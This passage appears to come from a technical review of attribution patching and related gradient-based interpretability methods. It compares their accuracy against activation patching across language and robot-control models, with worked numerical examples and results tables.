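### Networks with known reasoning

Kim and colleagues avoided these problems by training networks whose reasoning they had chosen. Their images are black squares, 64 pixels on a side, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. A rule assigns a label to each of the 12 possible combinations of objects. One rule gives the label 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, if the small box is present, the label depends on whether the large box is too, and otherwise it depends on the letter.

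The researchers trained a network on such images, then tested it on new images of every combination, including images that differ in a single object. The network's near-perfect accuracy on all of them confirms which objects its answer depends on, and so which objects a correct map should highlight.

One study tested ten saliency methods on networks that followed seven different rules. It counted a map as correct if the map's overlap with the true region made up more than half of their combined area. When the answer depended on a single object, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all had failures. When it depended on several objects, no method met the standard on average, including the plain gradient and GradCAM, which had passed the randomisation tests. Maps for networks with different rules also became hard to tell apart, so a user could not have worked out the rule from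 the map. Results were generally even worse with natural backgrounds.

### Why a map may not predict behaviour

Some limits apply however good the benchmark is. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Linear means that if the features do not interact, each one gets the score it would get by itself. The main theorem concerns using these scores to infer how the model would behave if the input changed. For even moderately flexible classes of models, one cannot conclude that such inferences are better than random guessing without strong further assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm.

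Two made-up functions of one feature show how this can happen:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method, whose scores add up to the change in output, must give x a score of 1 for both. If x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g falls to 0.88, so the score alone can't be used to predict whether increasing x will raise or lower the output.

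Activation patching measures something narrower, the effect of a specific patch. If the patch moves x from 0 to 1, the exact effect is the difference between the outputs at those two points, which is 1 for both functions. That value is correct even though the functions behave differently at 1.1. Attribution patching is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it directly, but the same difficulty arises if a researcher uses a score from one pair of prompts to predict what a component will do on others.

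*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, equally good models may rank them differently, and no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A patching experiment avoids this conflict because its results describe one fixed model and need not match those from a retrained copy.

### Screening with gradients, then patching

When attribution patching serves only to shortlist components, the practical measure of its accuracy is how much work the shortlist saves. Kramár and colleagues count the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest exact effects:

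1. Compute a score for every component.
2. Sort the components by absolute score.
3. Patch them one at a time in that order and record the exact effects.
4. Stop when the K components with the largest effects are among those patched, and add the cost of step 1.

An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an underestimate can add hundreds. If nine of the ten components with the largest effects rank in the first nine places but the tenth ranks 400th, finding all ten takes 400 patches, whereas a perfect ranking would take ten. Only an experimenter who already has the exact effects can tell when to stop, so this patch count is useful only for comparing methods.

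Kramár and colleagues score each method by dividing the compute it needs to find the top K components by the compute a perfect ranking would need. They then take a geometric mean over all values of K, with weight 1/K, so the top 1 to 10 components count about as much as the top 100 to 1,000. They compared the methods on four Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. AtP\* did better than ordinary attribution patching, which beat all the alternatives. AtP\* can score worse on this measure than a version without GradDrop, because GradDrop's extra backward passes add compute even when they find nothing new. When the researchers required the methods to find only 90% of the top components, the remaining false negatives of AtP\* were a small minority.

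Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the clean and source prompts were unrelated passages from a large collection of text, rather than controlled variations of each other. This is tentative evidence, from a single pair, that the gradient can estimate a patch well even if the patch is not a well-designed experiment.

These results concern ranks. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how closely the scores matched the sizes of the exact effects, because they assumed that anyone who needed the sizes would patch the highest-ranked components anyway.

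### A bound on what the screening missed

After checking the top 1,024 components, say, a researcher still doesn't know whether an important one is further down the list. Patching all the others would defeat the purpose. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random groups of components and use statistics to limit how large a missed effect could be:

1. Choose a random subset of components, including each with a small probability such as 1%, and patch the whole subset at once. With many prompt pairs, choose a random pair each time.
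2. Repeat this many times and record the effect of each patch.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. If effects roughly add up, this difference d estimates the component's own effect.
4. Choose a threshold θ and, for each unchecked component, test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ in size. The test statistic is t = (θ − |d|)/s, where s is the standard error of d.
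5. Take the largest p-value among the unchecked components, and find the lowest θ for which it is still below the chosen level, such as 0.01.

This θ is an upper bound, with 99% confidence, on the effect of any component the screening missed. Tests usually start by assuming there is no effect, but the hypothesis in step 4 is that a large effect remains, and the researcher wants to reject it. Using the largest p-value makes a separate correction for the number of components unnecessary, because the bound holds only if the data rule out a large effect for every component.

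For a single component with d = 0.02 and s = 0.01, the 99% bound is about 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.043. Four times as many samples would halve s and, if d stayed the same, lower the bound to 0.032. With many components, some of the differences will be large by chance. Among 100,000 independent components with no effect, the largest |d| would typically be over four standard errors. The bound would then be well above zero even though there were no effects for the screening to miss.

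The method assumes that effects are approximately additive. If components interact in pairs, the expected error of d is the inclusion probability times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others, which is a reason to keep the subsets small. The t-test also assumes roughly normal data, which Kramár and colleagues found reasonable on inspection. In one of their examples, the bound reached the size of the largest real false negative after a moderate number of samples. In another, with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added samples. When they analysed many prompt pairs, the procedure took much less computation than verifying 1,024 components on every pair.

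### Two robot models with opposite results

Attribution patching can be accurate for one model and useless for a similar one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared it with activation patching in two robot-control models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. Both models receive camera images and a written instruction, and both generate movements with a separate transformer module.

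The researchers took 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways. They substituted synonyms, substituted more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversed directions ("left" to "right"), named an object not in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They patched clean activations into the corrupted run after the self-attention block of each layer. The metric was the training loss, which compares the model's output with the demonstration. They also measured the exact effects for some layers.

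| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5, without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

None of the correlations for π0.5 is statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that they were calculated from only about 60 compared effects, but that is enough to show that a strong correlation is very unlikely.

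Reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. In layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, attribution patching predicted small positive effects, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and much larger, from about −0.05 to −0.35. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect, which would fit a near-zero gradient, but they did not test this. Removing the reversed directions improved the rank correlation only slightly, so other errors must also have lowered it.

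A high correlation does not guarantee that the scores are the right size. If every score were half the exact effect, both correlations would be 1. For GR00T N1.7, the figures support using the scores to rank layers, but a researcher who wants to report an effect should still measure it by patching. The poor result for π0.5 also concerns changes to a whole layer's attention output, and the GPT-2 comparison showed that the estimate can fail for large activations. The GR00T N1.7 result shows that it doesn't always fail there, so the only safe course is to check a sample of scores against exact effects in each model.

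### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

Such a sample can also improve the scores of components outside it. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang look for patterns in the errors (exact effect minus estimate). In GPT-2, where four components carried most of the error, the errors on a single prompt also tended to share a sign, and a component's error tended to recur on other prompts of the same task. Their method, Guided-AP, uses the shared sign to correct scores on a single prompt:

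1. Compute the attribution patching score of every neuron in a layer.
2. Sort the neurons by absolute score, divide them into eight equal groups and draw eight neurons at random from each.
3. Patch these 64 neurons, calculate the error of each score, and take the median.
4. Patch the 192 neurons with the highest absolute scores among the rest.
5. Use the exact effect for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to the score of every other neuron.

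Suppose the errors in a pilot sample of five neurons are −0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. The median is 0.2, so an unmeasured neuron with a score of 0.5 gets a corrected score of 0.7. The median is less sensitive than the mean to a few very large errors, and it gave better results in all nine combinations of model and task. The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. Corrections based on the median error of the 256 highest-scoring neurons made the scores worse in eight of the nine combinations.

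The main baseline was a simpler procedure that uses the same running time to patch the highest-scoring neurons and leaves the other scores unchanged. The table gives the reduction in average absolute error relative to this baseline.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 17.4% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Factual completion | 26.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 19.9% | 10.9% | 13.7% |

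In Qwen3-32B, the 256 measurements cover only 1% of a layer's 25,600 neurons. But the gains depend on how consistent the errors are. On Gemma, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign in only about half of the cases. Rescoring the same Gemma estimates against more precisely calculated effects also lowered the gains to between 10% and 23%.

For single neurons in these layers, the linear estimate was already good without correction. In a comparison on 30 Gemma prompts per task, the absolute errors of uncorrected attribution patching summed to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the total absolute effect, and Guided-AP reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. Both procedures also found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The correction adds the same number to every unmeasured score, which leaves their order unchanged. It therefore improves estimates of size but can't identify an important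 neuron that attribution patching ranked far too low.

### Errors that recur across prompts

A second version of Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. Zhang, Zheng and Wang tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, covering under 3% of all head-prompt pairs for Qwen3-8B. They then added each head's average measured error to its average score on 100 new prompts, without patching anything on those prompts. Heads they had not measured kept their original scores.

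On factual completion, this correction cut the error in the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5. The gradient scores were essential to it. Estimating the averages from the 1,600 measured effects alone gave an error 6 to 15 times larger.

On the indirect-object task, though, the correction raised the error for Qwen2.5 by 52%. The researchers attribute this to having measured each head mainly on prompts where its score was high, since its errors there may not be typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's true average error is 0.1 but its average error on the selected prompts is 0.25, correcting by 0.25 leaves an error of 0.15 in the other direction.

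To choose which heads to patch on a new prompt, Guided-AP also learns the typical size of each head's error, because the average can hide large errors. If a head's error is +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, its average error is zero, so no fixed correction will help, but patching the head will. The results were mixed. Where learning which heads to patch helped at the smallest budget, it took an estimated 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to save as much computation as the learning had used. For shorter analyses, it was more efficient to patch more of the highest-scoring heads.

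### A perfect estimate of a misleading patch

All these comparisons treat activation patching results as the correct answer. Activation patching correctly measures the effect of an intervention, but researchers usually want to know how the model produces its behaviour without one. The intervention's effect can differ from a component's role in normal operation, for example when the model has redundant components.

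A patch can also have a large effect through a mechanism that the model was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and describes it for subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions. Researchers use subspace patching to look for a direction that represents a particular feature, such as which of two names comes first.

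The problem appears even with an activation of two numbers, (u, d). Suppose that later layers ignore u and that the metric equals d. The activation is (−1, 0) on the patched run and (1, 0) on the source run. Only u differs between the runs, and it doesn't affect the metric, so patching u, d or the whole activation leaves the metric at 0.

Suppose we now patch only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. This adds (1, 1) to the activation and moves it from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The patch uses the difference in u to switch on d, which was inactive in both original runs. This raises the metric from 0 to 1 and makes the diagonal misleadingly appear to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts.

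Attribution patching gives a score of 1, exactly equal to the effect of the patch, because the gradient is (0, 1) and the change in activation is (1, 1). A test of agreement would therefore show no error, even though the diagonal plays no part in how the model distinguishes these prompts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their subspaces. The objection to the definition is reasonable, since many directions contain some part that later layers ignore, and this alone is no reason to reject them. But the patch in the example still has an effect that neither the whole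 activation nor either of its parts has.

For attribution patching, the risk is greatest when researchers score learned features, which correspond to directions, or search for the direction with the largest effect. Patching the whole component as well would expose the problem in the example, because that patch has no effect. This illusion does not arise for whole heads, but even if each head's effect is estimated correctly, the highest-scoring heads may not form a working circuit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang note this limitation of their corrected scores, which estimate the effect of patching each component alone.

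## Which repairs from the saliency literature work on attribution patching?

Guided-AP corrects attribution patching scores with exact measurements. Vision researchers had no exact measurements, so they tried to improve the gradient. Language-model researchers have adapted several of their repairs. Some average gradients along a path, some change the rules of the backward pass, and others add a term for curvature. All beat ordinary attribution patching in some tests, but the repairs that find the best circuits don't always give the best estimates of the effect of patching a single component.

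### One component's path or the whole input's

Integrated gradients is complete because it divides the whole change in output among the features. Suppose we move the input from the baseline x′ to its actual value x in small steps. In each step, the output changes by the sum of each feature's gradient times the distance that feature moves. Each feature's score is the total of its own terms across all the steps, so the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′). If the output is flat near x, the last steps add nothing, but the scores still include the earlier steps where the output changed.

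If only one component moves along the path, its score is the whole change, which is the exact effect of patching it. Moving one component at a time therefore fixes saturation, but it takes more compute than activation patching. Each point on the path takes a forward and a backward pass, about as much compute as three forward passes, while activation patching measures the same effect with one forward pass. Zhang and Wang use this version as a standard of accuracy. With ten points for each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, they count 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at about 25 GPU-days per task.

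Moving the whole input at once takes one set of passes however many components there are, but it divides the total change among the components instead of measuring the effect of changing each one alone. For example, the inputs of f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) are redundant at (1, 1). If only x₁ moves to 0, it scores 0, which is its exact effect. If both inputs move to 0 together, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each input scores 0.5 and the scores add up to the total change in f.

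The joint path also gives credit to redundant components that single patches miss under both noising and denoising. In the circuit (A AND B) OR D, patching A or B alone has no effect in either direction, so even a perfect estimate of single-patch effects would give them both zero. But if we write the circuit as AB + D − ABD and move all three values from 1 to 0 together, the average gradient is 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for D.

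### EAP-IG

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the joint path to edge attribution patching (EAP), the version that scores connections. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in m equal steps.
2. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the loss at the input of every component.
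3. Average these gradients over the blends.
4. Score the connection from component u to component v as u's activation difference dotted with the average gradient at v's input.

With the researchers' setting of m = 5, EAP-IG takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP. It also runs the model on blended embeddings, which don't correspond to any real text.

Completeness no longer holds when integrated gradients is applied to internal components instead of inputs. Suppose an internal activation is h = x², the metric is h², and the input x goes from 0 to 1. The metric rises by 1. Its gradient with respect to h is 2h, which averages 2/3 over evenly spaced values of x. Multiplying this average by the change in h, which is 1, gives a score of 2/3. Spacing the points evenly in h instead would give exactly 1. At about the same time, Marks and colleagues proposed a method that interpolates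 between activations in this way. According to Hanna and colleagues, it performs about as well as EAP-IG but is slower, because its running time grows with the depth of the model.

EAP-IG also makes KL divergence usable as a metric in the noising direction, because the gradient of the divergence is zero on the clean run but not on the blended inputs.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. With each method's scores, they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections, and up to 2,000 where smaller ones failed, out of 32,491 in the model. They replaced the activations on all other connections with corrupted ones and measured faithfulness as

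(circuit's performance − performance on corrupted prompts) / (full model's performance − performance on corrupted prompts)

EAP-IG never did worse than EAP. It was better by about 0.1 for small circuits on the greater-than task, and by at least 0.2 at every circuit size on the task of naming a capital city's country. EAP failed most on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections. This was partly because many of the heads in them had no incoming connections and so could not pass on any information from the clean prompt. EAP also missed the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which the other methods scored highly.

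On the indirect-object task, though, path averaging did not produce circuits as faithful as those from activation patching. With the logit difference as the metric, circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of 0.6, while those from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's total error in estimating the exact effects was not consistently lower than EAP's, though its scores correlated better with those effects, at above 0.8 on every task. Over all the connections in the model, EAP's ranking was closer to the one from activation patching. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 connections, which matter most to a small circuit.

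Earlier studies had judged EAP by how many components of a known circuit it recovered, and it did well on this measure. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still be unfaithful, because a single missing connection can be essential. They also ran circuits on one another's tasks. The circuit for hypernyms (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and the circuit for capitals had a node overlap of 0.58. On the capitals task, the hypernym circuit recovered 61% of what the capitals circuit achieved, but on the hypernym task, the capitals circuit recovered only 20% of what the hypernym circuit achieved. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference.

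EAP-GP, published by another group in 2025, also aims to reduce saturation in circuit searches, and Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve faithfulness. But a better path does not guarantee a stable result. Méloux and colleagues used a method of the EAP-IG type, and the circuits they found varied greatly with data and settings.

### Replacing the backward rules

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) repair the gradient one operation at a time. DeepLIFT replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input, which requires both runs. If a patch moves an attention score from 6 to −2 and the attention weight falls by 0.878, this ratio is 0.878/8, or 0.11, and multiplying it by the change of −8 gives the exact change in the weight. LRP uses a single run and treats part of each operation as a constant, so that the rest is linear.

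Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference δ from attribution patching but multiply it by coefficients from LRP instead of the gradient. RelP needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass. The rules for a transformer are:

| Operation | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| LayerNorm | treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| GELU and similar activation functions | use output divided by input as the slope |
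| Attention | treat the attention weights as constants |
| Product of two activations (a gate) | halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favours positive contributions |

The LRP rule for activation functions, which replaces the slope with output divided by input, can correct a wrong sign. If a patch raises a GELU neuron's input from −1 to 1, its output rises by 1.00. The slope at −1 is slightly negative and predicts a fall of 0.17, while the LRP rule predicts a rise of 0.32. But when the input starts at −4, output divided by input is almost zero, so RelP still misses a neuron that the patch switches on.

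Treating attention weights as constants avoids the flat parts of the softmax because no gradient passes through the softmax at all. Queries and keys therefore always get zero attribution, and an earlier head gets no credit for changing where a later head attends. The query-key fix of Kramár and colleagues instead recomputes the attention weights exactly.

LRP's rules are also designed for a reference of zero. If both factors of a product uv go to zero, the product falls by uv, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 2uv because the estimate includes the loss once for each factor. Halving the estimate gives the right answer. But if a patch changes only u, the ordinary gradient is exact, and halving it gives half the true effect. One factor often stays nearly the same between two similar prompts, so a rule that is right for removing a component can be wrong for swapping its activation.

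Even so, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's estimates correlated better than attribution patching's with the exact effects measured by activation patching. They tested both methods on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, and scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. The gains were smaller for attention outputs than for the other two. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP.

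A few very large errors can bring a Pearson correlation close to zero, so the figure of 0.006 doesn't necessarily mean that attribution patching carried no information. It was already known to give bad estimates for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The LayerNorm rule alone probably didn't bring the improvement, since Baroni and colleagues saw no benefit from removing LayerNorm entirely.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of learned features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and took far less compute to find. For neuron circuits, RelP was somewhat better. However, researchers have to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and the proofs against modified backward rules are a reason to be cautious about rules that favour positive contributions.

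### Softmax redistribution

Edin and colleagues propose a different treatment of attention in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). They identify a problem they call attention self-repair. Attention weights sum to one, so when a head attends less to one token, the softmax redistributes that weight to the others. If another token carries the same information, the head's output hardly changes.

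Let gᵢ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the attention weight wᵢ. The gradient with respect to the attention score sᵢ is then

∂M/∂sᵢ = wᵢ (gᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼgⱼ)

Suppose two tokens each carry the answer (g = 1) and have an attention weight of 0.495, while an irrelevant third token (g = 0) has a weight of 0.01. The gradient with respect to either answer token's score is 0.495 × (1 − 0.99), or about 0.005. Removing one of these tokens from the head's attention lowers the metric by only about 0.01, because its weight shifts almost entirely to the other, but removing both lowers it by 0.99.

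GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) makes three changes to the backward pass. It computes the softmax gradient at a higher temperature, holds the LayerNorm factor constant, and rescales gradients where activations multiply each other. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives the specific rules for attention. The forward pass uses the normal attention weights, but the backward pass uses the gradient of softmax(s/2), where s is the attention scores, which spreads attention more evenly. The backward pass also halves the gradients through the product of query and key and through the product of attention weight and value.

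In the example, a temperature of 2 changes the backward-pass weights to 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, which raises the gradient for each of the first two scores from 0.005 to 0.015. The new gradient is a less accurate estimate of the effect of a small change in one score alone, but it better reflects how much the two tokens matter together. Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for GIM in circuit finding, and each of the three changes contributed to them.

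### Adding the curvature term

The leading error of attribution patching is ½δᵀHδ, so an obvious repair is to compute this term and add it to the score:

corrected score = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H is far too large to store for a whole model, but Zhang and Wang need only its product with δ. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result with respect to the activation to get Hδ. This Hessian-vector product takes one additional backward pass. In their timings, the whole procedure takes 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as attribution patching.

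If δ is large, a single correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. The error of each step scales with the cube of its length, so the error bound for all K steps is proportional to 1/K².

We can use the attention weight σ(s), where s is one token's score relative to the others, to see how each repair behaves when a patch starts on the flat or the steep part of the sigmoid curve.

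| Method | Score goes from 6 to −2 | Score goes from −2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact change in weight | −0.878 | 0.878 |
| Attribution patching | −0.020 | 0.840 |
| Constant attention weights (RelP) | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax gradient at temperature 2 (GIM) | −0.181 | 0.786 |
| One second-order step | −0.098 | 3.399 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.920 | 0.907 |
| Average of four midpoint gradients | −0.890 | 0.890 |

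One second-order step recovers little of the effect when the patch starts on the flat part of the curve. When the patch runs in the other direction, the same step turns an estimate that was 4% too low into one almost four times too high, because it extrapolates as if the curve kept getting steeper. The four midpoint gradients, taken at scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, are more accurate than five second-order steps and take less compute.

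A second-order correction doesn't help where a function is flat, because the curvature there is zero too. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient and the second-order term are both zero, so the corrected score is still 0, but moving x to 0 changes the output by −1. Averaging the gradient along the path gives the correct value, because the slope is 1 on the second half of the path.

### The reliability score

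The same curvature term can indicate which scores need checking. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M(a)·δ|)

Despite the score's name, a high value means the estimate is unreliable. In the sigmoid example, the score is 4.0 for the patch from 6 to −2, whose effect attribution patching misses almost completely, and 3.0 for the reverse patch, whose effect it gets nearly right.

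The researchers tested the score on 3,600 attention heads and neurons of Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score worked much better when the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest activation differences or effects.

A reliability flag can identify a head whose effect attribution patching underestimates. One example is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, which helps detect the repeated name in the indirect-object circuit. Its exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold for flagging. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. A researcher who saw the flag could also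 patch the head to measure its exact effect.

### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that fixes for one local nonlinearity, such as those in AtP\* and GIM, are therefore incomplete. For heads scored by their outputs, the error can only arise downstream. In a comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, AtP\* reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9% and GIM reduced it to 2.6%, so each left more than half of the error. The second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%.

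For neurons, however, the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% when the researchers scored them by their inputs and 4.3% when they used the outputs. The exact effects are the same either way, so most of the error from using inputs must come from the neuron's own activation function.

The claim about neurons is based on comparing the curvature of the whole network with the curvature of the activation function f. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated, and correcting scores with ½f″(z)δ² gave errors above 750%. But that formula gives the error in the neuron's output. Converting it to an error in the metric requires multiplying by the metric's gradient with respect to that output, so a bad match is unsurprising without this factor.

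### How much error remains

Zhang and Wang's main experiment covers attention heads in fourteen combinations of model and task. They averaged the absolute errors in the scores of the five heads with the largest exact effects, then divided by the range of the exact effects. The indirect-object prompts swap names, but the greater-than and factual prompts replace the third token with a random one, so those pairs are not controlled contrasts. The table gives errors in percent.

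| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
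| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – | 21.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
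| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

On four of the five models, five steps removed most of the error on indirect-object prompts. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to activation differences too large for a second-order approximation, much like the overshoot from −2 to 6. Five steps brought the error down to slightly below that of ordinary attribution patching.

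Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time. With the same number of backward passes, it was about as accurate as the multi-step correction, and the differences were not statistically significant on seven of nine tasks. The paper also reports that, on the Pythia-410M indirect-object prompts, the multi-step correction with five steps beat integrated gradients with 35 points using less than a third of the compute. That comparison is weak because integrated gradients had a lower error with ten points than with 35.

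On factual prompts, most of the error remained with every method. Curvature can't easily explain this, because averaging along one component's path must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. An error of 64% after ten points would require a very irregular path. On the Pythia-410M indirect-object prompts, the error did not fall when the number of points increased from ten to 35. Some of the remaining error may therefore have another source, such as a difference between the intervention the researchers measured and the one they differentiated.

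At 8 billion parameters and above, the single-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, compared with an estimated 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang attribute the saving to computing one Hessian-vector product for all components at once and reading off each component's part. As described, this product also includes interactions between components. If M = a₁a₂ and both activations change by 1, M has no curvature in either activation alone, but each component's part of the shared product is 1. Computing a separate product for each component excludes these interactions, but each product takes a forward pass and two backward passes, about five times the compute of patching that component directly.

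The multi-step version has the same difficulty at every step, because each component needs its own intermediate activations. Its low errors are good evidence that curvature causes much of the inaccuracy on indirect-object prompts. The case for using it to save compute is weaker, because exact patching would take less compute than a separate multi-step correction for each head. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that Guided-AP had a lower error on Gemma-2-9B neurons than the second-order and path-averaging corrections at the settings it tested.

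### Circuits on the MIB benchmark

Circuit researchers often care less about the size of each effect than about whether the selected components work together. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, ranks methods by the faithfulness of their circuits. It keeps more and more of the highest-scoring connections and records how much of the model's performance they recover. There are two summary measures:

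- CPR is the area under this curve when the circuit keeps the connections with the highest signed scores, which favour the right answer. Higher is better.
- CMD is the area between the curve and a perfect match with the full model, when the circuit keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores. Lower is better.

Zhang and Wang ran the benchmark's public test on six combinations of model and task. Each cell gives CPR, then CMD.

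| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 1.19 / 0.035 | 1.83 / 0.032 | 2.11 / 0.025 | 2.24 / 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | 0.27 / 0.041 | 1.64 / 0.019 | 1.57 / 0.018 | 1.76 / 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 / 0.086 | 1.15 / 0.070 | 0.95 / 0.060 | 1.33 / 0.027 |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 1.28 / 0.045 | 3.29 / 0.054 | 1.35 / 0.051 | 2.15 / 0.054 |
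| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 / 0.071 | 1.58 / 0.078 | 1.80 / 0.092 | 1.97 / 0.051 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 / 0.037 | 1.60 / 0.043 | 1.76 / 0.024 | 1.94 / 0.017 |

Five second-order steps gave better circuits than EAP or EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six rows. EAP-IG always had a higher CPR than EAP, but its CMD was worse on all three Gemma tasks. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. So the EAP-IG circuits with a CPR of 3.29 are good at the task, but they don't reproduce what the model does.

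### Why the rankings disagree

A method can win on circuits and lose on single components because a circuit test replaces many activations together. Suppose the metric is

M = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.1x₃

and all three components are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Component | Exact effect of removing it (size) | Score from a joint path (size) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
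| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If we choose a one-component circuit by exact single-patch effects, we get x₃, which recovers 0.1 of 1.1, or 9% of the metric. Using the joint path's scores instead gives x₁ or x₂, either of which recovers 91%, even though two of the three scores are wrong by 0.5 as estimates of single-patch effects. A version of attribution patching that estimated those effects perfectly would therefore do worse on this circuit test than the joint path.

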